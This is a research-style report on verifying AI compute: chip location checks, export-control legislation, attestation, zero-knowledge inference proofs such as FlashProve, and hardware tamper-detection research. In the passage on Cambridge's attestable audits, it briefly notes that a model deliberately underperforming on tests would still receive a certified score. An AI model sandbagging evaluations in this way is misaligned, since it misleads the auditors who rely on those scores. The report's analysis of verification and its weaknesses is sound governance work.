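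Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number in one frontier training cluster. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. At roughly $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 GPUs.

Megaspeed also shows the weakness of relying on the seller. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it over suspected diversion of chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at first defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and told reporters that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, and that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates were involved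 but had found no proof. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. A customer that obstructs inspections is unlikely to run the monitoring software honestly.

Other chipmakers appear to be behind Nvidia on location checks. ServerNews lists AMD and Intel among the companies building their own monitoring platforms for large clusters, but doesn't mention a location check in those platforms. Intel contributes indirectly, since Lucid uses the protected environments in Intel's server processors.

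| Check | What it shows | Who gets the result | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Timing works on chips already on sale | Researchers and policymakers | The key, the host computer and the landmarks |
| Lucid Computing | Which enrolled machine ran which model, and roughly where | Customers, and any regulator they show it to | Intel's and Nvidia's keys, Lucid's registry and landmarks |
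| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | Which GPUs an operator has and where, with signed identity on newer chips | Operators, and American officials who audit them | Nvidia's certificates, attestation service and servers, and the operator's installation |

### The Chip Security Act and the demand for checks

The Decoder reported that US authorities had also hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips, and that a conspirator in one smuggling case had told an accomplice to look for them. Smugglers can throw away a tracker in the packaging, but they would have to break into a chip to remove the key inside it.

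Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the necessary technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. He wanted rules that would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, which covers only the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced GPU to verify an operating licence before it could connect.

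The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips in foreign countries. It would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act does not guarantee a market for ping-based location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the definition, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman objects that periodic visits give a smuggler time to move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors use short notice. Infobae reports that written declarations from companies would also count. If Commerce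 settled for those, Lucid would gain very little from the law.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that pings would be the most cost-effective option. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays that interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account. Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, but the release of Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible.

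By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still a bill. The Megaspeed affair had increased support for it, and lawmakers wanted to attach parts of it and related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House favoured adding chip restrictions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for tighter rules, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65% (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). His estimate was not specific to the Act.

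The Commerce Department has meanwhile changed the rules on its own authority. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework and requires licences for advanced chips sent to several more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also requires a licence for chips sent to any data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s.

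The new licensing countries increase demand for location checks, because officials will want evidence that licensed chips have not been moved. Location checks are not enough for the rental rule, because a chip can stay in Kuala Lumpur as promised and pass the check while a company in Beijing trains a model on it. Lucid's receipt identifies the model and the machine, but the rule depends on who the customer is and who owns that customer, which usually has to be established from company records.

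Location checks can't find chips that were never enrolled, so Congress is also considering a bill to reward whistleblowers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that they would receive 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House has yet to vote on it.

### What a treaty could reuse

The same physics would apply under a treaty. Even a government that controls every cable on its territory can only add delay. But the checks depend on who runs the landmarks, because a dishonest operator could report false times. Each party would therefore need its own landmarks close to the other's data centres. An embassy might host one, but many data centres are far from any embassy.

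Verifying a treaty would require more precise location checks than enforcing export controls does. An American official who wants to know whether a chip is in China can accept an error of 500 kilometres, but a treaty would allow China to have chips. The inspector would want to know whether a declared chip is still in its declared building rather than in a secret one an hour's drive away. This requires a landmark inside or next to the data centre. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would put the chip within 10 kilometres, but if signing takes even 1 millisecond, the limit widens to about 110 kilometres. An inspector who could install a landmark in the building could also count the chips, so the landmark's main benefit would be evidence between visits.

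A chip's failure to respond would also be harder to interpret under a treaty. An export official can refuse further sales to a customer whose chips stop responding, whereas a treaty partner might break off the agreement. GPUs at a large site fail every day, so some chips would always be unresponsive for innocent reasons. The parties would need to agree on how to account for broken chips, perhaps by letting inspectors see them.

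The keys are the part of these location checks least suited to an agreement between the United States and China. Every location check on an Nvidia chip relies on a certificate issued by Nvidia, an American company, and Fleet Intelligence sends the chip's evidence to a service that Nvidia runs. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. Chinese officials would have no independent way to confirm that a certificate for a chip in Texas was genuine. American officials would worry that a Chinese state laboratory could extract keys and load them onto decoys, and they would have no reason to trust the keys in Chinese-made chips.

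A separate location device beside each chip could carry keys from both governments. Commercial buyers have little reason to pay for one, because Nvidia's chips already contain a key that American regulators accept. The device would also need an enclosure like those TamperSec and others are working on, since an owner could otherwise unplug it and move the chip without it.

Treaty designers could still reuse the commercial work's landmark software, measurements of real network delays, and experience tracking 100,000 chips in many countries. Lucid also hosts a research cluster that gives outside safety groups access to frontier hardware, which could help people who want to try to break these checks before a government depends on them.

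Another possible benefit is a registry. If the Chip Security Act passed and Commerce chose pings, chipmakers would build a list of exported AI chips and their approximate locations, which is part of the directory Shavit wanted governments to keep. But the Act covers only chips in foreign countries. A Chinese negotiator would care most about chips inside the United States, which no American law would require to respond to pings.

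## Demonstrations using confidential computing, remote attestation and cryptographic proofs

The key that lets Nvidia confirm a chip's identity can also sign reports about the software on the machine. Since 2023, several groups have used such reports to show how a model was trained, what it scored in a safety test, or which model a server is running. Others have replaced the chip's signature with a cryptographic proof, which removes the need to trust a chipmaker. All of these demonstrations ran on hardware already on the market.

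### From a fused key to a released secret

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model in someone else's data centre. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and holds back the decryption key until the machine has shown what it is running. On a server with an Nvidia H100, the steps are roughly these:

1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a private key into the GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
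2. When the machine starts, each piece of software takes a hash of the next piece before handing over control. The hashes go into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Engineers call this measured boot.
3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The hardware returns a report that contains the number and the register's value, signed with the private key.
4. The key server checks that the certificate leads back to Nvidia, that the signature is valid, and that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old recording. It then compares the register's value with the value it expects.
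5. If everything matches, the key server releases the decryption key.

If the register's value is *R* and the hash of the next component is *m*, the new value is *H*(*R* ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joined end to end. Altered firmware changes the value when its hash is added and at every later step. An attacker would have to break the hash function to restore the expected value.

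The data centre's owner carries all these messages and could try to keep the decryption key. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual defence. The protected environment generates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one into the signed report. Only that environment can decrypt a secret encrypted with the public key.

The GPU's report describes only the GPU's own firmware and settings, but the program that loads the model runs on the host computer's processor. The H100 therefore needs a host processor with its own protected environment, such as those Intel and AMD sell, and the key server needs reports from both the GPU and the processor. Anyone relying on these reports must trust both Nvidia and the processor's maker.

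The checker also has to know what the expected value stands for. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it into an identical file, an outsider can read the code to learn what the measured program does. If the operator publishes only the value, an outsider can learn that the software has not changed since publication, but not what it does.

### Mithril Security's certificates for training

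Mithril Security, a French start-up, worked with the Future of Life Institute on the first demonstrations with an explicit governance purpose. In a joint post with Mithril, the Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that widely deployed hardware could already support many controls on AI computing, in response to critics who thought such controls would be unenforceable or require intrusive surveillance. The partners acknowledged that the security of the measures still needed testing and, for some uses, improvement.

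Their second project dealt with training. A model file does not show who trained the model or on what data. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) presented a proof of concept for a signed list of what went into a model. The resulting tool, AICert, relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet traces the idea to PoisonGPT, Mithril's earlier demonstration of how easily someone could pass off a manipulated model as genuine.

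The user first builds Mithril's operating system and records the measurements it should produce. AICert then starts a virtual machine on Microsoft Azure, checks the machine's attestation while opening an encrypted connection, and sends a file that names the base model, the dataset and the training settings. According to Mithril Security's instructions, the user gets back the fine-tuned model and an attestation report that ties the hash of the model to the hash of the training procedure.

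Mithril Security calls the result "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from, which is too strong. A TPM records which software started but not the GPU's computations, so an attacker who can tamper with the running machine could change the output without changing the record. The company also suggests that customers could prove their training data contained no copyrighted material, but a hash only identifies the dataset, and someone would still have to check its contents. The published procedure fine-tunes an existing model on one virtual machine, whereas a frontier training run would need consistent reports from thousands of machines.

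The Future of Life Institute, which was also a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG round, supported AICert.

### Auditing a model that the auditor cannot see

Schnabl and colleagues, all at the University of Cambridge, built a protocol for running safety tests without revealing the model's weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. Auditors want to keep the questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

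The developer uploads encrypted weights to a protected environment, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and test code. The environment runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest. It then publishes a signed statement in a public log, tying the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a user sends a question, a second protected environment loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The reply comes with a signature that links the model, the score, the question and the answer. This addresses a common worry about audits, that the company may test one model and serve another.

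The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. It worked, but slowly, because Amazon's environment had no GPU:

| | Protected environment, 4 processor cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
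| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

A test that needs 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues report that the protected environment costs 2.2 times as much as the same processor without protection, which itself costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU. Together, these make the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce this to about 5 times. The lower accuracy comes mostly from compressing the model to fit, which a larger protected memory would make unnecessary.

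Everyone involved has to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and signs the reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the report it trusts. This is attractive for a treaty, since one run could use an American processor and another a Chinese one. But using several environments weakens secrecy, because an attacker who breaks any one of them gets the weights and the questions.

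The signature also provides no evidence of the test's quality. If a model deliberately underperforms when tested, the protocol will certify a genuine but misleading score.

### Confidential inference as a product

AI companies want to use the same mechanism to protect their weights and their customers' data. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic described it in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a set of tools to protect both. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the mechanism uses a TPM to measure every stage of start-up and a key server that releases keys only when the measurements match. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called the design "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation".

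Google runs a service of this type, Private AI Compute. A server must pass an attestation check before it can take part, and Google compares the result with what it calls "internal reference values". This protects Google and its customers from a compromised server, but it does not help an outsider who does not trust Google.

According to noze, Nvidia's white paper on the H100's confidential computing excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its protection. University laboratories have since published physical attacks on protected environments.

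Start-ups sell confidential inference. Tinfoil, a Y Combinator start-up, offers open models such as Llama and DeepSeek R1 on cloud GPUs, and its *Launch HN* post promises that neither Tinfoil nor the cloud provider can see what customers send. Other firms add record-keeping. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a speaker used a medical imaging example to demonstrate a product that chains together hashes of the data and the code and records where a job ran and who ran it.

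*Is private inference real yet?*, a set of audits that includes checks from May 2026, rates how well private inference services keep their promises, in stages that start at 0. Tinfoil reached Stage 1 because the settings its operators can change do not affect the path of a customer's prompt. Redpill, which resells several providers' environments, got Stage 0 for both environments in which it was assessed. In one, the start-up script gave the operator a remote login. The script was part of the measured software, so the attestation report accurately showed genuine hardware running a program that let the operator in, and no check by the customer could fix that. In the other, the report left out so much that nobody could confirm which code it described.

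### Proofs that trust no chip

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the objections to attestation: it moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and it works only on certain GPUs, which excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A receipt signed by the provider is weaker still, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then send a reply with a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

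Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a shortcut for checking it in the 1970s. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For example, suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the claimed *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* is (1, 2), both sides equal (63, 143). If the last entry of *C* were wrongly given as 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the two sides would differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying takes about a trillion steps and checking takes about 300 million.

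Modern proof systems use related shortcuts on numbers that stay hidden behind the commitment. Proving takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. In *Sable* (2026), a single-GPU prover for language models, the intermediate values for 16,384 tokens take up several terabytes, so the prover recomputes them layer by layer instead of storing them. The proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips normally round, so most systems prove a whole-number copy of the model.

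Researchers first applied such proofs to testing. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that a developer publish benchmark scores with a proof that the committed model achieved them. The proposal had the same aim as the Cambridge protocol and did not need trusted hardware, but proofs were then far too slow for a frontier model.

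### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which greatly reduced the cost. Its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models, built the prototype with EPFL in Switzerland, MIT, and StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains. *AViD Workshop 2026*, by the organisers of a meeting on AI verification, notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to such a prototype, and that it has commercial appeal because it would reveal an insider who tampered with a deployed model.

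The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

- One H100 with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens a second.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
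- The provider prepares the commitment once per model, in about 39 minutes, and can then use it for roughly 16 million requests.
- A client downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once.

According to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, takes 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, which is several thousand times slower. Attestable, a company with a rival product, claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

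The proof covers a whole-number version of Maverick that always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services use rounded arithmetic and choose partly at random, so their replies differ. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary inference, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a check that requires an exact match unless it served the whole-number version. A looser check tolerates some mismatches, but it also allows them from a dishonest provider.

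Requests can have at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation has. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which companies also treat as secret. The time it takes to produce a proof might also leak something about the weights.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. They wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same results on every test. The program that produces the proofs has no such guarantee. A bug in it should not cause a false proof to be accepted, but it could cause a proof to reveal part of the weights. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research release and has announced no plan to use it with Claude.

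### The price of proving one reply in a hundred

The proofs take about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. The baseline is vLLM, an efficient open-source program, reading prompts on eight H100s. The prover processes 110 tokens a second, so a factor of 72 implies that each H100 in the baseline reads about 8,000 tokens a second.

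Proving one reply in a hundred would add 72% (0.01 × 72) to the GPU time a provider already spends reading prompts, or 94% at the heaviest load. Few companies would accept that. The percentage increase in total GPU time would be lower, because the baseline leaves out the time spent writing replies.

As with Shavit's chip inspections, though, the number of checks matters more than the share of replies checked, so a checker rarely needs so many proofs. Suppose a company answers a million requests a day, and customers pick 100 replies at random to check. The extra GPU time falls to 0.72% of prompt processing. If the company had used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, it would escape detection with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it had done so for only one reply in a thousand, it would escape about 90% of the time. Customers have to pick the replies after receiving them, because otherwise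 the company could use its better model only for replies it knew would be checked.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prover that commits to the whole computation and then proves only randomly chosen layers. It reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do without full proofs. The provider commits to a record of the run and reveals entries along random paths through it. This cut proving time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from minutes to milliseconds. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, found that methods for hiding a customer's prompt from the server can also be used to check which model ran, with little compute.

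Song's design, published weeks after FlashProve, comes closest to use in real services. It proves the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually performed, within an error limit for each operation. Song also wants it to hide the model's architecture, but has left part of that for later work. On five models, it accepted all of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of computation. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, since at the default setting a provider that skips just under half of the computation still passes.

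When the tolerated share of faked work is half, Song's design requires 105 random checks in each of three groups. A provider that faked half the work would pass one group with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The random choice of checks depends on the provider's own data, so the provider could retry in private. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing a group, or about one in two trillion. Lowering the tolerated share to a tenth requires 691 checks per group and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. A proof for a whole model with only 600 million parameters took a measured 450 seconds of GPU time. Song works alone, without an institution, and nobody appears to have reviewed the design yet.

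### This code ran here

| Demonstration | Who backed it | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AICert | Future of Life Institute | A given procedure produced this model |
| Attestable audits | University of Cambridge researchers | This model got this score, and gave this reply |
| Confidential inference | Anthropic, Google, and Tinfoil's investors and customers | The approved software holds the weights and the customer's data |
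| FlashProve | Anthropic, with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare | The committed model produces this reply |
| FlashProve-Next | Song, independently | Most of the computation behind this reply followed the committed model |

Each of these demonstrations verifies a claim about one model or one job. A treaty inspector would also need to know that the same chips did nothing else and that no other chips did undeclared work.

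Attestation can help an inspector account for a chip's time. The protected environment creates its keys at start-up and keeps them only in memory. If its responses to random challenges verify against the same public key all day, it has probably not restarted, so the owner has probably not swapped in a different program. This works only if the inspector has approved the software, including what it allows the operator to load, and the hardware resists tampering by the owner.

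Attestation, like Lucid's location checks, covers only enrolled chips. An operator could run permitted software on 90,000 enrolled accelerators and train a forbidden model on 10,000 unenrolled ones.

A cryptographic proof is even less tied to a place. Song states that it shows the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which GPU did the work. An operator could provide valid proofs for every customer's reply while secretly training another model in the same building. Proving all of the site's computation and comparing the total with its capacity would not work either, because proving takes 72 times as much compute as the original work, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 7.2 million more.

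Proofs look more useful for spot-checking declared work. For inference, FlashProve could replace the secure facility that repeats sampled jobs in Cankaya's network-tap design. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove a sample of 3,200 replies of 1,024 tokens each in a little over eight hours, so the overhead hardly matters at this scale. The limits on length, arithmetic and architecture matter much more. FlashProve also does not cover training, which most proposed agreements would restrict.

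Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use the proofs to confirm that a company serves only approved models. This use suits an agreement about deployment better than one about development. The regulator would need the fingerprint of each approved model, which the Cambridge log could supply if the two projects agreed on how to compute it.

Confidential computing could make inspection harder, because a protected environment hides its contents from everyone outside, including anyone reading the traffic between servers. If operators adopt it widely to prevent theft, a treaty would have to settle which programs may run inside and who holds the list of approved measurements. In today's commercial services, the operator usually decides both.

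## University hardware-security labs

Nvidia's confidential computing offers no protection against a skilled attacker who can open the server. Many experts in such attacks work at universities, in a field called hardware security. They study how to extract secrets from chips, how a factory could hide a malicious circuit in one, and how to prevent both. The field has its own journals and conferences, such as the IEEE symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust. Little of its research concerns AI agreements.

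Nine universities have a visible connection to this work, through researchers who either co-wrote the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues or received money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round.

| University | Researchers | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon State | Vincent Immler | Co-wrote the report; 2024 grant |
| North Carolina State | Aydin Aysu | Co-wrote the report |
| Texas at Dallas | Kanad Basu | Co-wrote the report |
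| Maryland | Ankur Srivastava | Co-wrote the report |
| Radboud, Netherlands | Stjepan Picek | Co-wrote the report |
| Nanyang Technological, Singapore | Shivam Bhasin | Co-wrote the report |
| Southern California | Not named in the grant list | 2024 grant |
| Worcester Polytechnic | Shahin Tajik, Fatemeh Ganji, Saleh Monfared | 2024 grant, shared with Massachusetts Amherst |
| Massachusetts Amherst | Daniel Holcomb | 2024 grant, shared with Worcester |

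### Research made for other devices

Some of these researchers had already solved parts of the verification problem for other reasons. In 2018 Immler and others published the battery-free enclosure that derives its key from measurements of its own walls. In 2019 Bhasin and Picek, with two colleagues, showed how to work out a neural network's architecture from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running it. They presented this as a way to steal trade secrets, but an inspector would read the same kind of signal with the owner's consent. Gargiulo and Kulp drew on similar work for their power classifier, citing a magnetic method for catching people who secretly mine cryptocurrency on someone else's GPUs and a long-range method for reading a model's architecture from a GPU's emissions.

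O'Gara and colleagues' citations suggest that hardware security and AI governance were largely separate fields. They cite seven papers on detecting tampering or destroying a chip in response, and none of the titles mentions AI. The proposals they cite for governing AI chips come almost entirely from think tanks and policy researchers.

Much of the research on tampering deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, which use far less power than an AI accelerator, and aims to protect a chip's user rather than to check on that user. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice and listed its compatibility with leading AI chips as an unsolved problem.

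### What the workshop asked of the field

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They examined four mechanisms: certificates about training and inference, checks on how many chips work together, location verification, and offline licensing. All four depend on components that chipmakers already sell, such as protected environments, secure memory and counters. Their first request to hardware-security researchers was to test these components against an owner with unlimited physical access.

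A secure counter is one example of a part that is difficult to build. A licence or a cap on computation needs a count that can only go up, but users can reset the counters that GPUs already use to count their operations. The count also has to survive a power cut, and memory that keeps data without power is slow to write and wears out. If the chip saved its total once an hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase the record of that work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a small capacitor that stores enough charge to save the total when the power fails. Alternatively, a chip that saves hourly could add an hour's work to its total at every start. This would remove any gain from cutting the power, but honest owners would lose part of their allowance at each restart. For a number that seldom changes, such as how many licences the chip has used, the chip could burn a tiny fuse for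 each increase.

Each solution gives an attacker a new target. The chip's owner might time a power cut to corrupt the saved data, or heat the chip to slow the clock that determines when a licence expires. Hardware-security labs routinely test for such attacks.

Their second request was for better enclosures. Besides adapting the electrical mesh, they suggest an "anti-tamper radio", which other researchers published in 2021. A transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver records how they reflect. Opening the enclosure changes the reflections, which can trigger key deletion. This could avoid the kilometres of fine line that a mesh around a whole server needs. Fans and flowing coolant might also change the reflections, so someone would have to test it on a running AI server.

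O'Gara and colleagues also want designs to vary. If part of the security circuit used logic that the maker can reconfigure, an attack on one version would work on only a fraction of the chips. They add that owners replace AI chips every two or three years, which limits the time attackers have. This turnover helps less under a treaty, because an old chip with a known flaw can still train models.

They expect that testing protections on real AI chips may be difficult without help from the chips' designers. They suggest starting with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. One of the grantees started with FPGAs.

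### Two projects from Worcester

Large AI chips often consist of several smaller pieces, called chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer. An attacker could swap a chiplet or add a listening circuit to the base. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) checks for such tampering through the power supply that all the chiplets share. Circuits on a trusted chiplet switch on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the supply voltage ripple, and sensors on the same chiplet measure the ripple. Any extra wire or circuit nearby changes the ripple slightly, even if it is dormant. The verifier compares the measurements with those from a chip known to be genuine.

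The verifier chooses the switching circuits, sensors and frequencies at random each time so that no one can replay an old result. The FPGA layout had 32 switching circuits and 32 sensors. Choosing three switching circuits and four sensors gives about 178 million combinations for each set of frequencies, but the verifier can use only those it recorded beforehand. The team detected both a hidden malicious circuit and a change to the interposer.

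O'Gara and colleagues call for this kind of method in their report, which lists the joints between chiplets, memory and interposer as places to attack. Using it on an AI accelerator would require the chipmaker to build in the sensors. It would also require a genuine chip for the first recording, which a government that distrusts the factory might be unable to get.

The second project needs no change to the chip. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a collaboration between Worcester and Massachusetts Amherst, assume in their hardest case that the owner may have altered both the GPU and its host computer. An outside challenger sends the GPU a task and times the answer. They tested four kinds of task:

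- The GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, which takes many parallel guesses.
- It performs a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processor cores do not speed up the chain.
- It multiplies large matrices, which uses the same circuits as AI work.
- It hashes data that should be in its own memory, which takes longer if the data are somewhere else.

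Suppose an idle GPU needs 60 seconds on average to solve the hash puzzle. If a hidden job takes half of its capacity, the average rises to 120 seconds. Solving times depend on luck and typically differ from the average by about as much as the average itself, so a single result is weak evidence. Averaging over 100 puzzles cuts the uncertainty to a tenth, about 6 seconds for the idle GPU and 12 for the busy one, so the challenger can easily tell them apart.

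The memory task relies on a chip reading its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from its host. An H100 could read 80 gigabytes from its own memory in about 27 milliseconds, but would need about 1.25 seconds to fetch the same data over its host link, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. At the May 2026 AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to build verification on such memory challenges, or on proofs that a chip has erased its memory. A chip that has to keep its memory full of the inspector's data has no room for a secret model. The proposal would avoid fitting new hardware to data centres.

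Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. An operator with thousands of identical GPUs could use a spare one to answer a challenge meant for a busy one. The matrix task is hard to pass to a smaller GPU or a distant cloud, but an identical chip in the next rack would probably be fast enough. An inspector could challenge every declared chip at once, but the operator could still use an undeclared one. The hash puzzles also use considerable power and take up capacity that the owner could sell.

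### Attackers who could test governance hardware

Academic teams demonstrated physical attacks on commercial protected environments in 2025 and 2026. Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks on Nvidia's confidential computing and a longer series of attacks on protected environments in Intel and AMD processors. These results would be a problem for a treaty that relied on current products. They also show that universities have people who could find flaws in new verification devices before governments depend on them.

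A firm or donor that hired a university laboratory to attack an enclosure would learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If three graduate students opened the enclosure unnoticed in a month, a state could too, but if they failed, a state laboratory with better equipment might still succeed.

Any such result would also go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes are getting cheaper, as are focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip. Chipmakers need ever better tools to find faults in their own products, and attackers can use the same tools. A device that passed in 2026 would need testing again before a treaty took effect in 2030.

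### A hundred people in San Francisco

The largest gathering with published attendance figures is the AViD workshop of 17 May 2026, which drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held it alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic security conference, so that researchers already in San Francisco could easily attend.

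That number overstates the involvement of hardware-security laboratories. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists eleven speakers, seven of them with university posts, but only Tajik came from one of the nine universities in the table. Several others work on cryptography, machine learning or software. Proving which model a company is running was among the topics that attracted the most attention, and cryptographers can study it without opening a chip. Tajik spoke about detecting tampering through the physical properties of AI hardware. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to rule out bugs, could remove many flaws in software and hardware.

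Verification research has also been presented at machine-learning venues, which offer a useful audience, but most people who know how to attack a chip go to other conferences. In July 2025 O'Gara and colleagues presented their report in a ten-minute talk at a workshop on technical AI governance, part of a machine-learning conference. The workshop's second edition, held in Seoul a year later, included a paper on detecting hidden training from GPU readings.

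### Why more laboratories have not joined

The best-supported explanation is secrecy among chipmakers. O'Gara and colleagues name the lack of cooperation as a likely obstacle, and Monfared and colleagues describe GPU firmware as closed code that only the vendor can sign. Researchers can reverse-engineer a commercial chip, but this takes months before the actual project can start. *ChipletQuake* used an FPGA, which shows that a laboratory can do useful work without Nvidia, but a test on an AI accelerator is still missing.

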